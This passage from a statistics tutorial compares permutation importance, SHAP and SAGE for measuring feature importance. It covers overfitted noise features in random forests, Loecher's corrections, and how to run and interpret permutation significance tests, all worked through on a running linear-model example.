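The same steps work for a group of features. The analyst shuffles their columns together, so each row gets all the group's values from one other row. If the features are independent and the model only adds up their effects, the group's score is the sum of the features' individual scores. X1 and X2 together score 2.04.

Interactions break this rule. SLDS-LMU's slides use a model f = x1·x2 + x3, in which each feature is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Under squared error, x1, x2 and x3 each score 2. The group of x1 and x2 also scores 2, because shuffling either one is enough to randomize their product. Adding their single scores would count the product twice. Correlated features can have the opposite effect. If Y = X1, X2 is an exact copy of X1, and the model is f = ½x1 + ½x2, each feature scores 0.5 alone but the pair scores 2.

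In the Pinterest study, Arun and colleagues found large gaps of this kind. For one of the model's outputs, the changes in AUC from shuffling the 189 groups one at a time added up to a rise of 6.6%, while shuffling all of them at once raised AUC by 3.1%. For click-throughs, the changes from the individual shuffles added up to a fall of 10.7%, but shuffling all the groups at once produced a rise of 2.0%. An analyst who wants to know what a set of features contributes together should shuffle the whole set at once.

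### What the spread over shuffles measures

scikit-learn's *permutation_importance*, the function that computes these scores, shuffles each column five times by default and returns the mean and the standard deviation over the repeats. The standard deviation describes how much a single shuffle varies, and it settles at a fixed value as repeats are added. The standard error of the mean is that standard deviation divided by √K, and it shrinks toward zero. For s5 in the diabetes example, it is 0.050/√30, or about 0.009.

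That 0.009 measures only the randomness of shuffling. All 30 repeats use the same held-out rows and the same trained model, so it does not measure how much the score would change with other patients or after retraining. Arun and colleagues give the mathematical reason. A single shuffle already gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed value that depends on the rows and the model, and averaging over R shuffles only divides the variance of that estimate by R.

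They also compared ten shuffles of 15,000 rows with one shuffle of 150,000 rows, which requires the same number of predictions. The ranking from the single shuffle agreed better with a reference ranking from 1.5 million rows, with a rank correlation 0.11 to 0.28 higher, depending on the metric and the output. They recommend using computing power for more rows where these exist, and using three to five repeats for smaller samples or noisy metrics.

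With enough shuffles, an analyst can use the standard error to make almost any nonzero score look significant, as the running example shows. About one in six sets of 100 held-out rows gives the useless X3 an average score of 0.06 or more. On a set where the average is exactly 0.06, the standard deviation over single shuffles is also about 0.06, so with 10 shuffles the standard error is 0.019 and the average score is about 3 standard errors above zero. With 1,000 shuffles it is about 32 standard errors above zero, although the data haven't changed and X3 still has nothing to do with the label.

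The standard deviation doesn't have this defect because it doesn't shrink. When a feature is independent of the label and of the other features, its real column is one more random arrangement, so the loss on the intact rows should look like a typical shuffled loss. A permutation test is based on comparing the two, but it still concerns only the fixed model.

Intervals that look alike can therefore cover different kinds of variation. *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) distinguishes an interval for a fixed dataset, which covers variation from the shuffling, from an interval for the wider distribution the data came from. The error bars in SLDS-LMU's chart of a bicycle-rental model are of the first kind, running from the 5th to the 95th percentile of results across shuffles. In that chart, shuffling the year raises the mean absolute error by 816.

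Some analysts also retrain the model. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) reports the ratio of shuffled to original root mean squared error for a model of 86 cases. Its procedure splits the cases into five folds, retrains the model for each fold and shuffles each feature 200 times per fold. Only one feature, the share of cases in the largest class, had a ratio above 1 in at least 97.5% of its 1,000 values. But those values come from only five trained models with largely overlapping training data, so they carry much less information than 1,000 independent results would.

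### The z-score for random forests

An early test for random forests made the mistake of treating repeats as data. Each tree in a forest has its own permutation importance, computed on its out-of-bag rows. Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler proposed dividing the average over trees by its standard error:

z = mean importance / (σ / √T),

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' importances and T is the number of trees. They treated z as a draw from a standard normal distribution, so that a large value would count as significant.

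Strobl and Zeileis (2008), in *Danger*, tested this on simulated data with five features, only one of which was related to the label. They varied the number of rows and the number of trees between 100 and 500 and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. A sound test should have more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect, when there are more rows. Its power should not depend much on the number of trees, which the analyst can choose freely. In the simulations, power rose with the number of trees and was zero when the number of rows was large compared with the number of trees.

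Using four times as many trees halves the standard error and so doubles z, without any new data. But z falls as the number of out-of-bag rows grows, because σ, and with it the standard error, grows faster than the mean importance. Strobl and Zeileis concluded that these properties invalidate any statement of significance based on the test. They also found its null hypothesis unclear, because shuffling a feature breaks its link with the other features as well as with the label.

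For claims about a learner, Burk and colleagues now offer a corrected t-test. The analyst splits the data at random many times, retrains on each training part, and computes permutation importance on the rest. The retrained models share many training rows, so their scores are not independent, and Ewald and colleagues explain that the ordinary variance estimate is too small. Nadeau and Bengio's correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/J + n_test/n_train instead of 1/J, where J is the number of splits. With 25 splits that each train on 90% of the rows, the factor is 0.15 instead of 0.04, which nearly doubles the standard error. Burk and colleagues cite one study that recommends 10 to 15 retrained models and another that recommends 25.

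For random forests, *Efficient permutation testing of variable importance measures* presents permutation tests that check step by step whether more shuffles are needed. In simulations, these tests kept the false positive rate at the chosen level with considerably fewer shuffles than a conventional test.

### What the score can answer

Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If X1 lowered the label instead of raising it, and the model had learned this correctly, both coefficients in the formula 2βb would be −1.0 and the score would still be 2.0. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) points out this limitation and recommends also using SHAP values or partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with a feature.

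The standard score is also an average over rows, so it doesn't explain any single prediction. Casalicchio and colleagues define a version for one row, which replaces the row's value for a feature with the values from other rows and averages the change in the row's loss. For the row with x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 2 and a label of 1.2, the expected scores are 1.40 for X1, 0.08 for X2 and 0.09 for X3. X3 helps on this row, although it is useless on average. The calculation needs the label, so it can't be done for a new case whose outcome is unknown.

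A feature that the model doesn't use always scores 0, even if it is informative. If training had dropped X2 from the model, β and the score would both be 0, even though X2 affects Y. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and advises checking the model's performance on held-out data first. A feature with no link to the label can also score above zero when it is correlated with other features, because shuffling then creates unrealistic rows.

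A low score also doesn't prove that a feature is safe to remove. Arun and colleagues used their system to choose 32, then 48, then 59 of the 111 features in Pinterest's search model to remove, with each set containing the previous one. The models retrained without these features were about as accurate as the original in offline tests. But in a live test with users, removing all 59 worsened one of the company's secondary measures, and Pinterest removed only the set of 48.

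## Why the two scores disagree on the same model

The scores below are for the running example's model, f(x) = 1.0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·x3. A feature's fitted coefficient is β and its true coefficient is b. The permutation importances are expected values on new rows.

| Feature | β | b | Mean absolute SHAP | Mean squared SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
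| X2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| X3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

The useless X3 scores well above X2 in both SHAP columns, while permutation importance ranks X2 higher and gives X3 no importance. Both calculations are correct.

With independent features of variance 1, a feature's mean squared SHAP is β² and its permutation importance is 2βb, where β is its coefficient in the model and b is its true coefficient. Mean squared SHAP depends only on the model, so any feature with a sizeable β gets a sizeable score. Permutation importance also depends on b, because it is calculated using the labels. X3 scores above X2 on mean squared SHAP, but its permutation importance is 0 because its true coefficient is 0.

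The two scores disagree in the table because of the errors the model made in learning from 25 rows. If it had learned the true coefficients, β would equal b, every permutation importance would be exactly twice the mean squared SHAP, and the two rankings would be identical. More training data brings the model closer to the true coefficients. With 2,500 rows instead of 25, a fitted coefficient would typically be off by about 0.02 instead of 0.2, and X3's mean squared SHAP would be around 0.0004, against 0.04 for X2.

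Mean absolute SHAP can also disagree with permutation importance when the model is perfect, because squared error gives extra weight to large effects. Suppose one feature equals 1 in 1% of rows and 0 otherwise, and adds 5 to the label when it is 1. A second feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and has a coefficient of 0.2. The rare feature has the lower mean absolute SHAP, 0.10 against 0.16, but the higher permutation importance, 0.50 against 0.08. Mean squared SHAP ranks the two features in the same order as permutation importance, at 0.25 against 0.04.

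### Training rows and held-out rows

Permutation importance gives X3 its score of 0 only on rows that the model has not seen. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that on the training rows of a least-squares model, shuffling a feature raises the loss per row by 2β² times the feature's variance in those rows, averaged over all shuffles. If that variance is 1, the scores in the running example are 2.0 for X1, 0.02 for X2 and 0.18 for X3, which is the same ranking as SHAP's.

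The reason lies in how least squares works. It chooses the coefficients so that the errors left over in the training rows are uncorrelated with every feature. Let e be the model's error on one row, x the row's value of the feature and x′ the value it receives in the shuffle. The shuffle changes the error to e + β(x − x′), and the squared error to

e² + 2βe(x − x′) + β²(x − x′)².

Over all rows and shuffles, the middle term averages 0, because e is uncorrelated with x in these rows and the shuffle does not depend on e. The last term averages 2β², and the true coefficient b does not appear in any term.

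In the 25 training rows, the label rises by 0.3 for each unit of X3 once the other features are accounted for, so least squares gives X3 that coefficient. Shuffling the column breaks this chance pattern and raises the loss. New rows do not contain the pattern, so shuffling X3 there does not raise the loss. X2's score is also too low on the training rows, at 0.02 instead of 0.04, because its fitted coefficient is too small.

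Held-out rows do not correct SHAP in the same way. The values of X3 in new rows have the same spread as before, the model still multiplies them by 0.3, and SHAP does not use the labels, so the mean absolute SHAP value stays at about 0.24. In *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of a handbook for the R package mlr3, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues note that the choice between training and test data matters less for Shapley values than for performance-based scores. This makes SHAP values convenient to compute, but they cannot reveal an overfitted feature even when computed on held-out rows.

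### SAGE: Shapley's formula applied to the loss

SHAP uses Shapley's formula to measure changes in the prediction, while permutation importance uses shuffling to measure changes in the loss. One can apply Shapley's formula to the loss to find out which of these two differences makes the scores disagree.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) did this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They called the result SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance. The formula and its weights are the same as for SHAP, but the value function is now

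v(S) = (average loss of always predicting the model's average) − (average loss with only the features in S).

A feature's SAGE value is the weighted average of how much the loss falls when the model gains access to that feature. The SAGE values of all the features add up to the model's total reduction in loss compared with always giving its average prediction. Covert and colleagues define absent features by the conditional version but, for speed, use the marginal version in practice. To estimate the values, their algorithm takes a row and its label, reveals the features to the model one at a time in random order, and records how much the loss changes at each step. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

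In the running example, the calculation is short. When the model has only the features in S, its prediction is the sum of their terms βx. Each feature in S then contributes (b − β)² to the expected loss, and each absent feature contributes b². Revealing a feature therefore lowers the loss by b² − (b − β)² = 2βb − β², whichever features the model already has. Every difference in Shapley's formula is the same, so

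SAGE = 2βb − β² = permutation importance − mean squared SHAP.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Mean squared SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| X2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Total | 2.04 | 1.10 | 0.94 |

The SAGE total is the drop in expected loss from 2.04, when always predicting the average, to 1.10, when using the model. Permutation importance is higher than SAGE by β², the extra loss caused by the wrong values that shuffling gives the model.

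This changes the conclusion for X3. Its SAGE value is negative because the model would do better without the column, but its permutation importance of 0 doesn't reveal this. Ewald and colleagues use a more extreme case to prove that a feature can have a non-zero SAGE-type score without being associated with the label. Their model is f = x1, and X1 and the label are independent, each with variance 1. The loss is 2 with the feature and 1 without it, so the SAGE value is −1, the permutation importance is 0 and the mean squared SHAP is 1.

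In the linear setting, permutation importance turns negative only if a fitted coefficient has the wrong sign. SAGE also turns negative when the sign is right but the coefficient is more than twice its true size, so it detects a kind of overfitting that permutation importance misses.

Shuffling can also measure predictions, if the analyst shuffles a column and records the average squared change in the prediction. In the running example this is 2β², or 0.02 for X2 and 0.18 for X3. That gives four combinations, with the scores for X2 and X3 in each:

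| Method | Change in prediction | Change in loss on new rows |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley's formula | Mean squared SHAP: 0.01 and 0.09 | SAGE: 0.03 and −0.09 |
| Shuffling | Squared change: 0.02 and 0.18 | Permutation importance: 0.04 and 0 |

Both methods rank X3 above X2 when the score measures impact on predictions, and below X2 when it measures impact on loss. SHAP and permutation importance therefore disagree because they measure different things, not because SHAP uses Shapley's formula.

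#### SAGE for one row, and on training rows

Covert and colleagues also show that a SAGE value is the average, over all rows, of SHAP values computed for the loss. On the example row, where the label is 1.2, the squared error is 1.44 for the average prediction and 0.09 for the model's prediction. The reduction of 1.35 splits into 0.90 for X1, −0.09 for X2 and 0.54 for X3. In this linear model, each of these values is the ordinary SHAP value times 2y − f(x), which is 0.9 on this row. X3 reduces the error on this row, though it increases the error on average.

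Because SAGE uses labels, it needs held-out rows as much as permutation importance does. On the training rows of a least-squares model, 2βb becomes 2β², and SAGE is 2β² − β² = β². This equals the mean squared SHAP value, so X3 scores 0.09, which hides the harm it does. *LLpowershap* (2024), which proposes a feature selection method, reports a corresponding pattern in classification models, where loss-based Shapley values for pure noise features were lower on unseen rows than on training rows.

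#### Where the identity fails

A feature's SAGE value equals its permutation importance minus its mean squared SHAP value if the loss is squared error, the features are independent and the model only adds up their effects. The equality can fail when features interact. Suppose x1 and x2 are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and both the model and the label equal x1·x2. Each feature then has a permutation importance of 2 and a mean squared SHAP value of 0.25. The difference is 1.75, but the SAGE value is 0.5. Shapley's formula splits the benefit of the product between the two features, while permutation importance counts it in full for each.

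Correlated features can give the two scores opposite signs. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X2 was a near-copy of X1 and neither was related to the label, but a fitted linear model contained the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. These two terms nearly cancel in the original data. Shuffling one column stops them from cancelling, so both features had positive permutation importance. Giving the model only one of the features does the same, so the marginal SAGE value function was negative for each feature alone.

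#### What SAGE is useful for

A score computed from the labels can reveal faults in new data that mean absolute SHAP could miss. When Covert and colleagues altered one column of a bank's marketing data at a time, the model became less accurate. After they added one to the month, the month's SAGE value was much lower than on intact data. In the running example, if someone recorded X1 with its sign reversed in the new rows, its mean absolute SHAP would still be 0.80, but its permutation importance would go from 2.0 to −2.0 and its SAGE value from 1.0 to −3.0.

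SAGE may add little to permutation importance for ranking features in an accurate model. Covert and colleagues drew several thousand subsets of features on each of five data sets, retrained a model on every subset, and checked how well the total importance of the included features correlated with the model's performance. The correlations for the two scores differed by at most 0.003 on every data set. Their paper calls permutation importance a "permutation test", although it involves no significance test.

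Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score as a rule for selecting features, because Shapley's axioms do not guarantee that the best subset will rank highest. In the running example, a negative SAGE value does mean that the model would perform better without the feature's term, but only because the features are independent and the model adds up their effects.

### Noise features in random forests

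A linear model can overfit a useless feature only through its coefficient, whereas a decision tree can do so at every split. The tree-growing algorithm picks the split that fits the training rows best, and features with many distinct values offer more candidates. A feature with two categories can split the rows in only one way, one with 20 ordered categories in 19 ways, and a continuous feature measured on 120 rows in up to 119. By chance alone, the split that fits best will more often be on a feature with many values.

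Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, measured how much this affects SHAP. The simulated data had 120 rows, a yes-or-no label and five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In each of 100 simulations, Loecher generated the label independently of all five features and fitted a random forest of 400 trees. Although no feature carried information about the label, the continuous feature and those with many categories had larger mean absolute SHAP values than the others. The forest's built-in importance score, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training rows, had the same bias, but more strongly.

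In another version, only the two-category feature mattered. The probability of a "yes" was 0.35 in one category and 0.65 in the other. The SHAP values of the four useless features were still inflated enough to distort the ranking.

The effect also appears in real data. Loecher trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and ID number. In the prediction for passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, and ticket class came a distant fourth. Randomly reassigning the ID numbers hardly changed the spread of the ID's SHAP values, so those values cannot come from information in the numbering.

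An earlier paper, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020), scored the same data by permutation importance on out-of-bag rows, the rows each tree had not trained on, and the ID got no credit. Computing SHAP values only on out-of-bag rows did not solve the problem, which fits the formulas above, since new rows do not change β². Multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the row's label before averaging did remove the ID's score.

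This works in the running example because a feature's SHAP value is βx, and the average of βx·y over new rows is βb. That gives 1.0 for X1, 0.02 for X2 and 0 for X3, exactly half of each permutation importance. Multiplying SHAP by the label makes it measure performance instead of each feature's effect on the predictions.

### Correcting SHAP for overfitting

Loecher's 2023 paper proposes a correction that keeps a separate value for each row. It rests on the idea that two forests trained on different rows should agree about a real effect and disagree about noise:

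1. Split the data into two parts, A and B, and train a separate forest on each.
2. For every row in B, compute SHAP values from forest B, which has seen the row, and from forest A, which has not.
3. For each feature, regress the values from forest A on those from forest B, and keep the slope.
4. Multiply the feature's values from forest B by that slope.

For a useless feature, the two sets of values should be nearly unrelated, so the slope is close to 0 and the scores shrink towards 0. In a simulation with 240 rows, one informative feature and four useless ones, the values from one forest explained 91% of the variance in the other's for the informative feature and at most 5% for any useless one. A final step can rescale each row's values so that they again add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A variant that needs less computation trains a single forest and compares the rows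 each tree trained on with those it did not.

The method would not help in the running example, although Loecher describes it as suitable for any type of model. Both sets of SHAP values for X3 would be linear functions of x3, so they would be perfectly correlated even though X3 is useless. If the model from the other part of the data gave X3 a coefficient of −0.2, the slope would be −0.2/0.3, and the "corrected" SHAP value would be −0.2·x3. The procedure would replace one model's error with the other's. The method needs a model flexible enough to fit noise in a different shape each time, as a forest does.

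*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find fragile SHAP values without training a second model or splitting the data again. The method keeps each tree's structure and considers how the predictions could change if a few extra rows with unknown labels landed in its leaves. A leaf predicts n/N, where n is the number of its N training rows that have the outcome. With m extra rows, that share could lie anywhere between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). Two extra rows would turn a prediction of 0.60 based on 50 rows into a range of 0.58 to 0.62, but a prediction of 1 based on 2 rows into a range of 0.5 to 1.

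A SHAP value for a tree is a weighted sum of its leaf predictions, so these ranges give an interval for each SHAP value. The cautious version of the method places the extra rows wherever they widen the interval most. For one patient in a diabetes model, the intervals for the absolute SHAP values were 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The first two overlap, so the order of those features is uncertain, but both clearly rank above age. The width of the intervals depends on how many extra rows the analyst chooses to add, so they are not confidence intervals.

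To get a score for the whole model, Zhu and colleagues take the smallest absolute value in each interval and average over the rows. Scores fall most for features whose SHAP values come from small leaves. In Loecher's five-feature simulation, this lowered the scores of the useless features with many categories. Zhu and colleagues state that the result is not an out-of-sample check, because it doesn't test whether an effect holds on new rows.

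Both papers also tried to separate informative features from noise in data with 2,000 rows and 50 features, 5 of them informative. Each number below is the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scores higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| The same, on out-of-bag rows only | 0.73 | not tested |
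| Loecher's sample-splitting correction | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Loecher's cheaper variant with a single forest | not tested | 0.85 |
| Smallest value in each interval | not tested | 0.83 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | not tested |

The correction that did best in Loecher's test did worse than uncorrected SHAP in the later test by Zhu and colleagues, where the single-forest variant scored highest. Differences between the forests may explain why sample splitting didn't help in the later test. Loecher grew every tree until its leaves could hold a single row, which makes overfitting more likely. Zhu and colleagues required between 5 and 20 rows per leaf in their main experiments, and if they did the same here, there was less noise to correct. They also averaged over only 5 repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 in their column may well be due to chance.

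Permutation importance did no better than plain SHAP in Loecher's test. When the real effects are weak, random variation in the scores can be as large as the effects, so the ranking can be poor even if a useless feature has an expected score of 0.

### SHAP as a description of the model

Whether SHAP's scores for noise features are wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. Loecher (2023) concludes that they are biased only as evidence about the real relations in the data. They describe the forest accurately, because its trees split more often, and nearer the top, on features with many categories. The same holds for X3 in the running example, which does affect the predictions.

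The corrections can therefore make SHAP worse at its original task. Passenger 42's ID did change the forest's estimate of that passenger's chance of survival. Sample splitting and rescaling reduce the ID's share of the prediction to almost nothing but keep the total the same, so the corrected values attribute most of the ID's effect to the other features. Someone checking how the forest reached its prediction would want the uncorrected values.

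If an ID number column has some of the largest SHAP values but a permutation importance near 0 on held-out rows, that is a sign that the forest has fitted noise. The analyst can drop the column and retrain.

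## Testing significance by shuffling

A large SHAP value for an ID number, alongside a permutation importance near 0, suggests that the SHAP value is due to chance. But neither score shows how large a value chance alone can produce. A permutation test estimates this by recomputing the score on many shuffled copies of the data, and then compares the real score with those results.

### The procedure

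1. Choose a statistic, such as a feature's coefficient, its mean absolute SHAP or the rise in loss when its column is shuffled, and compute it on the real data.
2. State the null hypothesis.
3. Choose what to shuffle. If the null hypothesis is true, the shuffled data must be as probable as the real data.
4. Shuffle, recompute the statistic and record it. Do this B times.
5. Count b, the number of shuffled values at least as extreme as the real one, and compute

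p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

In the running example, the statistic is X3's coefficient, 0.3. The null hypothesis is that X3 is independent of the label and the other features together. The analyst shuffles X3's column in the 25 training rows, refits the linear model, records the new coefficient, and repeats this 999 times. Suppose 133 of the 999 coefficients are at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. Counting the original coefficient too, the p-value is 134/1,000 = 0.134, so a useless feature would get a coefficient at least this far from 0 in about 13% of samples.

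The textbook calculation gives a similar result. The coefficient has a standard error of about 0.2, so the estimate of 0.3 is 1.5 standard errors from 0, which gives a p-value of about 0.13 under the normal distribution.

Mean absolute SHAP gives the same p-value here as the coefficient. In a linear model, it equals the absolute value of the coefficient times the average distance of the feature's values from their mean. Shuffling a column doesn't change that average distance, so the 133 copies with a coefficient of at least 0.3 in absolute value are also the 133 with a mean absolute SHAP of at least 0.24.

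#### Why the formula adds 1

The real data are one possible arrangement, so they count along with the B shuffles, for B + 1 in total. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

Many programs have used b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces the mistake to treating the p-value as an unknown quantity to estimate. Phipson and Smyth show that under the null hypothesis b/B is equally likely to be any of the values 0, 1/B, 2/B and so on up to 1. With 20 shuffles, two of those 21 values are at or below 0.05, so the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which matters little for a single test. But b/B can also equal exactly 0, which is a serious problem when an analyst tests thousands of features.

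#### How many shuffles

The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles, 0.005 for 199 and 0.001 for 999. In an example from the documentation for scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score*, a function that tests a model's cross-validated performance, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.810 on the real labels. Over 100 shuffles of the labels, its average accuracy is 0.505, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The real accuracy is more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average, but the function reports p = 0.010 because the minimum for 100 shuffles is 1/101.

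Two runs with different random shuffles give slightly different p-values. If the p-value from an unlimited number of shuffles would be 0.05, a run with 99 shuffles is typically off by 0.02 and a run with 999 by 0.007, so a result close to the significance threshold needs more shuffles.

A very small data set also limits how small the p-value can be. If three rows have the label "yes" and three have "no", the labels can be arranged in only 20 ways, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/20 except through random variation in the shuffles.

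### What to shuffle, and what each choice tests

"X3 is irrelevant" can mean several things, and a p-value refers to only one of them. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish these meanings in *Null importance*. A feature may be irrelevant because a given function never uses it, because it carries no information about the label (on its own or once the other features are known), because the best achievable loss is the same without it, or because changing it would not change the outcome. X3 is irrelevant in every sense except the first, since the fitted model gives it a coefficient of 0.3. Raskutti and colleagues advise comparing methods only when they test the same kind of irrelevance.

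In a permutation test, the choice of what to shuffle, and whether to refit the model, settles the null hypothesis.

| What the analyst shuffles | Model | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's column in held-out rows | Fixed | The feature is independent of the label and the other features together |
| The labels of held-out rows | Fixed | The model's predictions are independent of the label |
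| The labels of training rows | Refitted after each shuffle | The label is independent of all the features together |

The worked example above shuffles one feature's column in the training rows and refits the model. It tests the null hypothesis in the top row of the table, but its statistic comes from the training procedure instead of one fixed model.

#### One feature in held-out rows

This test uses the same losses on shuffled data as permutation importance, but the analyst counts how many are at least as low as the loss on the original data.

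The useless X3 happens to score 0.06 on the set of 100 held-out rows, which is 32 standard errors above zero when estimated from 1,000 shuffles. But the intact loss is only one standard deviation below the typical shuffled loss, and about 160 of 999 shuffled columns do at least as well as the real one, so the permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.16. The p-value stays near 0.16 with 10,000 shuffles, because extra shuffles only make the estimate of the null distribution more precise.

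X1 has a permutation importance of about 2.0 on such a set, and shuffled losses typically vary by only 0.3, so no shuffle matches the real column's loss and the p-value is 0.001. X2 has an expected importance of 0.04 with a spread of 0.02, and it reaches p ≤ 0.05 in roughly six out of ten sets.

The words "label and the other features together" are needed because, as Burk and colleagues note, shuffling a column breaks its links with both the label and the other features. Breaking either link may produce a small p-value, so a feature with no relation to the label can have one if it is correlated with another feature. Ewald and colleagues give an example without any correlation. X1 and X2 are independent coin tosses, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. X1 alone gives no information about Y, but X1 and X2 together determine it. A model that has learned this rule does no better than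 chance when an analyst shuffles X1. The test rightly rejects the null hypothesis, although X1 on its own is independent of the label.

#### Held-out labels

Shuffling the labels of held-out rows tests the whole model. In the running example, the expected loss is 1.10 on the intact rows. Shuffling makes the labels independent of the predictions, so the expected loss becomes the sum of their variances, 1.10 + 2.04 = 3.14. With 100 rows, the shuffled losses typically vary by 0.3, so the intact loss is far below all of them and 999 shuffles give p = 0.001. The result provides no information about X3 in particular.

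A small p-value also doesn't show that the predictions are good. Suppose a model overestimates the effect of X1 and predicts 3·x1. Its expected loss is 5.04, much worse than the 2.04 from always predicting the average label. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 11.04, so the test still gives a tiny p-value. That p-value is only evidence that the predictions are associated with the label.

The association may also be of little interest. Raskutti and colleagues describe models that predict how cells respond when researchers switch off a particular gene. The procedure itself changes a cell, whichever gene is switched off. A model that has learned only the difference between treated and untreated cells therefore predicts better than chance. To test whether a model has learned the effects of individual genes, an analyst would have to shuffle the gene names among the treated cells only.

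Mean absolute SHAP cannot be the statistic in this test. SHAP doesn't use the labels, so every shuffled copy gives the same value as the real data, b equals B, and the p-value is always 1. Shuffling X3's column in the held-out rows of the running example has the same result, because the column still contains the same values and the model still multiplies them by 0.3. Testing SHAP scores against the label by shuffling requires refitting the model.

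#### Training labels, with refitting

In this test, the analyst shuffles the labels before training and repeats the whole training procedure for each shuffle. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, study it as a way to assess whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data, and note that computational biologists have used it extensively. scikit-learn implements the test with cross-validation, so it trains and scores models on each shuffled copy.

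A permutation test must repeat every step that uses the labels after each shuffle. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffled the severity outcomes across subjects 200 times. Each time, it repeated the choice of model settings, the training and the evaluation on held-out subjects, but kept the features and the division of subjects into folds fixed. Choosing the settings only once, on the real outcomes, would have given the real run an advantage over the shuffled runs.

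Refitting a model for every shuffle can take a lot of computing. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a language model saw test questions in training by fitting small classifiers, called probes, to each layer of the model. With 25 layers, 5 folds and 1,000 shuffles, the direct approach would take 125,000 refits. A linear probe's predictions on held-out rows are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so the analyst can compute the matrix once per layer and fold, then multiply it by each shuffled list. The whole test then takes seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, whose predictions are not linear in the labels.

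Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance: a corrected feature importance measure*, use label shuffling to test each feature. Their concern was that random forests favour categorical features with many categories. SLDS-LMU's slides set out the steps of the method, known as PIMP:

1. Shuffle the labels, retrain the model, and compute the permutation importance of every feature. Repeat many times.
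2. Train the model on the real labels and compute the same scores.
3. Compare each feature's real score with its own scores from the shuffled runs, and use the p-value as the new importance measure.

Comparing each feature's score with its own null distribution corrects the bias. Even when the labels are shuffled, a model can split by chance on a feature with many categories, so the feature's shuffled scores are also high and an inflated real score no longer looks unusual. In the Titanic example, an analyst would compare the passenger ID's score with the scores it gets when the survival labels are shuffled.

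In step 3, the analyst may count the shuffled scores or fit a curve to them, such as a normal or gamma distribution. A fitted curve can give p-values below 1/(B + 1), so fewer refits are needed. But p-values that small depend on the curve's tail, where there are few or no shuffled scores to check the fit against.

#### The wider null distribution from shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels removes the signal of every feature at once, so the null distribution is for the case where no feature predicts the label. In the running example, X1 clearly predicts the label, and this affects the test of X3.

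The label has a variance of 2.04, of which X1 contributes 1, X2 0.04 and the noise 1. When the model is fitted to the real labels, it accounts for X1's contribution, so X3's coefficient varies only because of the noise, with a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. After the labels are shuffled, X1's contribution becomes extra noise, and the standard deviation of X3's coefficient rises to √2.04/√25, or about 0.29. The real coefficient of 0.3 is then only about one standard deviation from 0, and the p-value is about 0.29 instead of 0.13.

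The label-shuffling test is therefore too strict for X3. To reach p ≤ 0.05, the coefficient would have to exceed 0.56 in absolute value, and a useless feature's coefficient does so in about 0.5% of samples instead of 5%. The test also misses more features with small real effects. With 25 rows, it detects X2 in about 4% of samples, compared with about 17% for a test based on the standard error.

The p-value of 0.29 is still correct for the null hypothesis that no feature carries any signal, with X3's coefficient as the test statistic. The mistake is reading it as the p-value for X3 alone, given that X1 matters.

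#### Random assignment and causes

A small p-value from any of these schemes shows an association, which need not be causal. Raskutti and colleagues explain when a test of association also tests for a causal effect. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, as in a drug trial, people with different values do not differ systematically in anything else. The feature is then independent of the label exactly when changing the feature has no effect on the label. Patients' blood pressure is not assigned at random, so a permutation test on hospital records cannot provide the same evidence.

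### Effect size and significance

Suppose another analyst has 10,000 rows instead of 25 and gets a least-squares coefficient of 0.03 for some feature. The rest of the example stays the same.

| | 25 rows, coefficient 0.3 | 10,000 rows, coefficient 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Standard error of the coefficient | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| p-value from the standard error | 0.13 | 0.003 |
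| Spread of coefficients after label shuffling | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| p-value from label shuffling | 0.29 | 0.04 |

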